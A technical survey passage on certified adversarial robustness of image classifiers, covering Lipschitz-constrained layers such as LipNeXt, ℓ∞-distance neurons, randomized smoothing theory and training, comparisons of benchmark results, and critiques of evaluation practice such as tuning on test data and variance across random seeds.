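| BRO (block reflector orthogonal) | $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | Preserves them |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | Never increases them |
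| SLL | $x-2\theta D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b)$ | Never increases distances |

$A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning it equals minus its transpose, and both the Cayley formula and SOC's exponential series turn such a matrix into a rotation. If $A$ is 2 × 2 with entries 1 and −1 off the diagonal, Cayley gives a rotation by 90 degrees and the full SOC series gives one by about 57 degrees. BRO reflects the input, using a θ with fewer columns than rows. AOL rescales the columns of θ, which gives an orthogonal matrix if the columns are already at right angles and otherwise shrinks some directions. SLL is a complete layer with its own activation, and it adds its output to the unchanged input.

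Convolutions are harder to constrain because one small kernel acts on the whole image. Cayley and BRO layers apply a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and use the formula on each matrix. SOC applies its kernel repeatedly to approximate the series, so each prediction takes more computation as the number of terms grows. These layers are easy to implement incorrectly. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) built a shared library of them in *Orthogonium* and, while testing it, found critical errors in existing implementations.

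A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. A common training loss subtracts an offset such as $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. This trains the network to score the correct class above the others by the margin that a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ requires.

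### Activations that keep the gradient

ReLU never increases a distance, but it discards negative inputs and blocks their gradient, so some functions need larger layer norms than their slope requires. For example, $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ takes two layers of norm $\sqrt2$, whose product is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 would halve the slope.

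MinMax, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, avoids this loss. It only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ by placing MinMax between two layers of norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MinMax sorts this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. GroupSort generalizes MinMax to larger groups. Leino and colleagues found that MinMax gave their networks substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if their layers add their input to their output, as SLL does.

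### LipNeXt

Formulas such as Cayley's run inside the network at every training step, which makes large models expensive. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, instead start with orthogonal weight matrices and keep them orthogonal through the update rule. The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and updates the weights by

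$$X\leftarrow X\exp(\Delta).$$

Since $\exp(\Delta)$ is a rotation, $X$ remains orthogonal.

Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but Δ is small because large models train with learning rates around 0.001. When Δ's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use only $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$. This changes a vector's length by at most two parts in ten million. The same three terms would stretch vectors by 12% in the 57-degree rotation above, so SOC needs a longer series. For larger Δ, Hu and colleagues add one or two more terms, and they compute the full exponential once the norm reaches 1.

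Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the data the optimizer replaces $X$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix. At regular intervals it also returns to an earlier $X$ and applies half of the updates made since. Leaving out either step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost one percentage point at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Rounding is a separate concern. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can round a value by about 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

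LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix, then shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, one sixteenth in each of four directions. Further orthogonal matrices mix the result. Without the shifts, no information passes between positions before the final pooling. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted, and 53.6% with none shifted.

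Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolving a single channel with one kernel, wrapping around at the edges. They claim that the convolution preserves all distances only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift with a possible change of sign. As written, the theorem is too broad, because on a ring of four pixels the kernel $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ also preserves distances. But the claim holds for 3 × 3 kernels on images at least five pixels across. The reason is simple in one dimension, where a distance-preserving kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, some shift would make only the outermost two overlap, and their product isn't zero.

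The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With a share of one half, it can express everything MinMax can, but a share of three quarters worked best. LipNeXt uses the layout of modern image networks but not the attention mechanism of transformers. Attention multiplies the input by functions of that same input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit.

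To test scaling, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 1, just enough to change a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
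| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. Repeatedly doubling the depth, starting from 8 layers, adds 2.3 points, then 1.5, then 0.7, then nothing. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers did best. Earlier Lipschitz networks had stopped improving at much smaller sizes. Larger networks also need more training data. On CIFAR-10, further enlarging LipNeXt raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added artificially generated training images.

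### Networks for the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate guarantees little robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on images. Small changes to every pixel value add up to a large ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255.

If affine layers are constrained in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the absolute values of each neuron's weights can sum to at most 1. Consider a classifier that must detect whether any of $d$ black-and-white pixels is on. A neuron that weights the pixels equally can give each a weight of at most $1/d$, so one lit pixel raises its output by at most $1/d$, and the certified radius is at most $1/(2d)$. The maximum of the pixels is also 1-Lipschitz, but one lit pixel raises it by 1, which allows a radius of 1/2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that the $1/(2d)$ limit applies to this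 kind of task at any depth and width, with any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one number at a time. Preserving the gradient is therefore not enough in the ℓ∞ norm. The limit does not apply to MinMax networks, but they need depth proportional to $d$ to represent every true-or-false function of $d$ inputs.

A different kind of neuron avoids the problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the weighted sum with a distance:

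$$u(x)=\lVert x-w\rVert_\infty+b.$$

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an entry of its input and the matching entry of a weight vector $w$, plus a bias $b$. If no input value moves by more than ε, this output changes by at most ε. A network built from these neurons is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and half the margin between the top two class scores is a certified radius. The neuron can compute a maximum. For example, with every entry of $w$ set to −1 and $b=-1$, the input (0.6, 0.4) gives 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, the larger of the two values. Two layers can represent any Boolean function exactly, and deeper networks only slightly wider than the input can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

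Training is difficult because only the input value farthest from $w$ affects the output, so the gradient is almost entirely zero. Direct training changed fewer than 1% of the parameters in a pass through the data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore start with the ℓ8 norm, to which every input value contributes, raise the exponent gradually to 1,000 and finish with ℓ∞. The network becomes 1-Lipschitz only in that last stage, which is enough because only the finished network needs a certificate.

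SortNet, from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, uses all the values instead of just the largest. Each neuron shifts its inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting for every neuron would be slow, so SortNet fixes the weight of the $i$-th largest value at $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$. The weighted sum then equals the average result of dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest, so one random draw can replace the sort during training. For values of 0.6 and 0.4 with ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4. The random maximum is 0.6 half the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.4. With this method, a training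 pass through CIFAR-10 took 13 to 14 seconds.

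## How does random noise yield a certificate?

A Lipschitz network limits its sensitivity through the design of its layers. Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, because it limits the sensitivity of a vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, lets a base classifier $f$ label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\bigl(f(x+\delta)=c\bigr),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

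where every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A tiny change to $x$ may flip the label of one copy. But the cloud of noisy copies around $x$ overlaps almost completely with the cloud around a nearby input, so the vote shares can hardly change. For text, random substitutions, masks or deletions of words can take the place of Gaussian noise.

### From vote share to radius

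Earlier proofs for this method gave radii that were too small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Suppose the winning class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ keeps its prediction under every change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

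The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. Because $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, we can also use the simpler radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, this radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The simpler formula gives no certificate when $p_A$ is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still certify such inputs. If the top class has 45% of the vote and no other class has more than 20%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.18.

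The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known vote share. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ, and all anyone knows about $f$ is that it gives class A to 90% of the noisy copies of $x$. The worst $f$ assigns A to the points that the shift makes rarest and withholds it from those that become more common. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, how much rarer or more common a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst $f$ therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the shift, class A still has a share of

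$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves class A with at least 75% of the vote, and this guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at a shift of 0.64. The base classifier could have a flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone. A real network may be robust well beyond that radius.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave another proof, which links smoothing to Lipschitz networks. For any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$. In the two-class case, dividing $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $1/\sigma$ gives the radius.

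### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the certifier estimates them. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often it wins. They use fresh copies because the share of a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to be higher in that sample than its true share. A standard confidence limit for proportions turns the count into a value of $p_A$ that is too high with probability at most α. If this value exceeds one half, the certifier returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains.

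Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten. As with any probabilistic certificate, the probability of error is over the random noise samples, not over the changes an attacker might choose.

The certificate covers $g$, which depends on the exact vote shares, but a deployed system can only sample the votes. It therefore returns a label only if the leading class is ahead by a statistically significant amount, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images when it sampled 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain much more often by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius.

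The number of noisy copies also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993$, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the noisy copies of an image can be processed in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

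### Training a classifier to win the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network that labels noisy images badly will certify little. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Clean training images contain no such noise, so Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise of the same σ to them, a method known as Gaussian augmentation.

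SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial training. It looks for an altered input $x'$ that makes the smoothed classifier fail, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of $x'$. Write $F_y$ for the probability that the base network gives to the correct class. The attack maximizes

$$-\log\,\mathbb E_\delta\bigl[F_y(x'+\delta)\bigr],$$

which is the loss of the averaged prediction. The average of the individual losses looks similar but leads to weak attacks. Suppose that at one candidate input two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and at another 0.99 and 0.01. The second has the higher average loss, 2.31 against 0.92, because of a single terrible prediction. But the first does more harm to the smoothed classifier, since it lowers the average probability to 0.4 instead of 0.5.

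SmoothAdv estimates the expectation from one to eight noisy copies during training. Salman and colleagues used it to raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Adversarially training the base classifier without the noise gave noticeably worse certificates.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, avoid attacks and train on the certified radius itself. They add to the cross-entropy loss a penalty for each correctly classified example:

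$$\lambda\max\{\rho-R(x),\,0\}.$$

The penalty is zero once the radius $R(x)$ reaches a target ρ. A count of votes has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so MACER averages the network's probabilities over noisy copies of the input. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ also grows without limit near 0 and 1, which would make the gradients explode, but the target removes examples with very large radii from the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, training took 1.3 hours with Gaussian augmentation, 62 hours with MACER and 83 hours with SmoothAdv.

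### Average certified radius

Zhai and colleagues found it hard to rank methods by certified accuracy, because one method may have higher accuracy at small radii and another at large ones. So they also reported the average certified radius over the test set, assigning misclassified images a radius of zero. Many later papers used this average to claim progress.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should abandon this metric. A classifier that gives every input the same label gets a unanimous vote every time, so its certified radius on the class it gets right grows without limit as the number of samples rises. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 samples, this useless classifier has an average radius of 0.913, slightly higher than the 0.909 of a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies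 of every input correctly.

Improvement on easy images also raises the metric far more than improvement on hard ones. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To show the effect, Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian augmentation to concentrate on easy images. They discarded hard training images, showed the easiest ones more often and chose noise that made images harder for the network to classify. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

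| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The network that ignored hard images has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy at radius zero. It, MACER and SmoothAdv all make real gains at large radii, but the average doesn't show the accuracy lost elsewhere. Small differences in the average are also unreliable. Zhai and colleagues found a higher average for MACER than for SmoothAdv at all three noise levels they tested, while Sun and colleagues found the reverse at all three. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and reporting the best certified accuracy that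 any noise level achieves at that radius. Where the number of samples varies, they prefer to compare the whole distribution of $p_A$.

### Removing the noise first

Another way to make most of the votes correct is to denoise each noisy copy before classifying it. The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, so $f$ can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this idea, using denoisers trained for the purpose.

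Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise. Such a model expects an image in the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\delta$, where δ is standard Gaussian noise and the step $t$ sets the noise level. Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which

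$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8. They then ask the model for its estimate of the clean image in a single pass. Image generators usually take many small steps, but each step adds some new noise, and the classifier was more accurate on the single-pass images.

Without retraining either model, this method certified 76.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method. At radius 1.0 it certified only 32.1%, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method. The classifier had been pretrained on a much larger image collection, so the denoiser may not account for all of the gain at radius 0.25.

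Retraining still helps, and Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% at radius 0.25 by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain that retraining helps because denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Each denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate. They search for the noise whose denoised images most mislead the classifier and train on those images, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

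### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.9 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.4 levels on a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that noise of a different shape cannot help much. They consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the sum by $d\varepsilon$, so an ε of $\sigma/\sqrt d$ moves it by one standard deviation. With two classes and $p_A=0.9$, their bound implies that no symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value can guarantee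 more than 1.75 times the Gaussian's ℓ∞ radius at the same σ. Uniform noise over an ℓ∞ box does worse in high dimension because its guaranteed radius shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the result to noise of any kind in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to $d$ on at least 99% of the input values. They conclude that for large images the noise will eventually obscure the content.

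That conclusion is too pessimistic for images whose extra pixels are redundant. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide image with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large for the bigger image as for the smaller one. This exactly offsets the fourfold rise in $\sqrt d$, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Using information beyond the votes may also avoid the limit, since *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar limit only for certificates based on the votes alone.

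### Certifying with fewer samples

A user who needs only a fixed radius can often stop sampling early. For a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5, $p_A$ must exceed 0.69, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to show this at α = 0.001. Predicting the radius with a second neural network is faster still but gives up the guarantee. In the tests of *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for about a fifth of the test images, by roughly 30% on average.

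The amount of computation needed for sampling matters most for large models. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* for models that answer a text prompt about an image. They keep the prompt fixed, add noise to the image and have a second language model judge each answer as harmful or harmless. These judgments are the votes, so a certificate shows that no small change to the image can turn a "harmless" majority into a "harmful" one.

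They estimate that $n$ samples give, on average, a fraction

$$1-1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

of the radius that unlimited samples would give, provided that $p_A$ is mostly above 0.7. At α = 0.001, $z_\alpha$ is 3.29, so the fraction is 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. Tests on the open model LLaVA 1.6 with harmful prompts agreed well with the formula. With 100 samples, the average radius was about half of that with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as minimal, which is hard to square with losing half the radius. The saving in time is large, though. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38.

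The judge can also be wrong. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid for the true verdicts if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers but makes no other mistakes would label 60% of answers harmless when only 50% are. The certificate would then hold for the judge's verdicts but not for the true ones.

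## How much certified accuracy has been reached on images?

Certified training now reaches a certified accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits at a small radius. On photographs, the gap is much larger and grows with the radius.

The table compares leading results from different families. The AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the LipNeXt figures from Hu and colleagues. "Retuned" marks older methods for which Kaulen and colleagues found better training settings. The smoothing rows show Carlini and colleagues' results with a diffusion denoiser. These rows omit clean accuracy because it depends on the noise level, which can differ between radii.

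| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| | | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | VNN-COMP 2026 network | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| | | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
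| | | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.25 | Smoothing | – | 79.3% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
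| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | – | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing | – | 54.3% |
| | | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

No family leads in every case, even within the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, SortNet is 4.5 points ahead of AD-CERT at 8/255 but 8 points behind at 2/255. AD-CERT had the best results among the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compared, but a network from the 2026 verification competition beats it on both measures at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP with better settings is 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT.

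### Different norms, different attackers

Rows with different norms cannot be ranked against each other, because their certificates cover different attackers. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's 81.7% is for the ℓ2 norm and AD-CERT's 65.08% is for ℓ∞. Each image has 3,072 values, so LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255. Its certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who shifts every colour value by one brightness level, while AD-CERT's does. Changing a single value by three levels is well within LipNeXt's certificate but outside AD-CERT's.

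The same ℓ2 radius guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius on data sets with larger images. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.09/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a seventh of the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees on CIFAR-10.

Some smoothing papers use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With an ℓ1 radius of 3, an attacker can repaint one pixel in any colour. At that radius on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. The new method replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input and the class probabilities with a fitted distribution. The table leaves out this result because it isn't a proof about the original network unless the calculation also bounds the errors of both approximations.

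### Smoothing against Lipschitz networks

On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothing certifies 54.3% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. Part of the difference comes from data, because Carlini and colleagues got the smoothing result with a classifier pretrained on a larger image collection. But in 2019 Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% at this radius with a network trained on ImageNet alone. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since reported further gains for denoised smoothing.

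On CIFAR-10, the published results for LipNeXt and smoothing use slightly different radii. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28. Linear interpolation puts it at about 72% at 0.25, where smoothing reaches 79.3%.

LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take far less computation than smoothing. The computation smoothing needs also limits how thoroughly researchers test it. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically use 1% of ImageNet's validation images, or 500 pictures. With that many, a result of 54% has a margin of error of more than four points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 250 pictures, for a margin of about six points. A gap of 32 points is far larger than these margins, but many of the differences between rival smoothing methods are not.

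### What fair tuning did to the rankings

Papers on certified training often compare a new method with figures copied from older papers, which used different training schedules, weaker verifiers or less tuning. To remove these differences, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) puts six certified-training methods into one code library, uses the same seven-layer network and verifier for all of them, and tunes each method systematically.

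Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. When a batch was too large for memory and had to be split, some programs computed these statistics separately for each part. Other programs changed the statistics between the attack and the loss calculation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one used to compute the loss. Networks trained with many of the published settings also overfitted the training images, so Mao and colleagues penalized large weights more strongly.

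Most results improved, and the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gained the most certified accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The table shows the gap in certified accuracy, in points, between IBP and the best newer method before and after.

| Benchmark | Lead over IBP in earlier papers | Lead over IBP in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
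| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Mao and colleagues stress how much the relative gap narrowed on MNIST at radius 0.3. IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than its best rival in earlier papers, but only 2.48% more after tuning. On photographs, however, the newer methods keep most of their lead at the two small radii, where it was largest to begin with. Mao and colleagues suspect that smoothing research has the same problem, because its papers also differ in architecture, training and noise.

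### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of clean and certified accuracies per method can still mislead, because a trainer can usually give up some clean accuracy for more certified accuracy. Two methods may look different only because their inventors chose different balances between the two. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which no other setting of that method improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

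For each method and benchmark, a search algorithm tuned all the settings together over 300 training runs. Fast, incomplete verifiers scored the resulting networks, and α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best. These are three points from each method's Pareto front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy listed before certified accuracy.

| Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
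|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

All four methods contribute to the combined front at this radius. IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two older methods, do best when clean accuracy matters most, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy matters most. The differences are small throughout. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are so close that Kaulen and colleagues suspect interval-based training has reached its limit there.

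At smaller radii the newer methods keep a clear lead, but the search still improved the older ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy from CTBENCH's 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. Kaulen and colleagues credit much of the gain for IBP and CROWN-IBP to a gradual shift from the clean loss to the interval loss, which later work had dropped. On TinyImageNet, the search raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from CTBENCH's 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%.

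Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings behind these gains by looking at results on the test images, as earlier researchers commonly did. To see how much this inflates the figures, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every front found this way was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all were. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, if the new networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images.

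Few groups have the computing power for such comparisons. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours. Certified accuracy fell a little, but the fronts still contained mostly the same networks. Long time limits therefore raise the published accuracies but do little to show which method is better.

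### How much depends on the random seed?

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007. It certified an average of 54.3% of the images across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst seeds were 83 points apart.

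Le and Cao compare this spread with the largest gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and are reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. They argue that picking the best seed does not solve the problem, because a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. When they split the test images into halves, the seeds' results on the two halves agreed closely for MNIST, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars.

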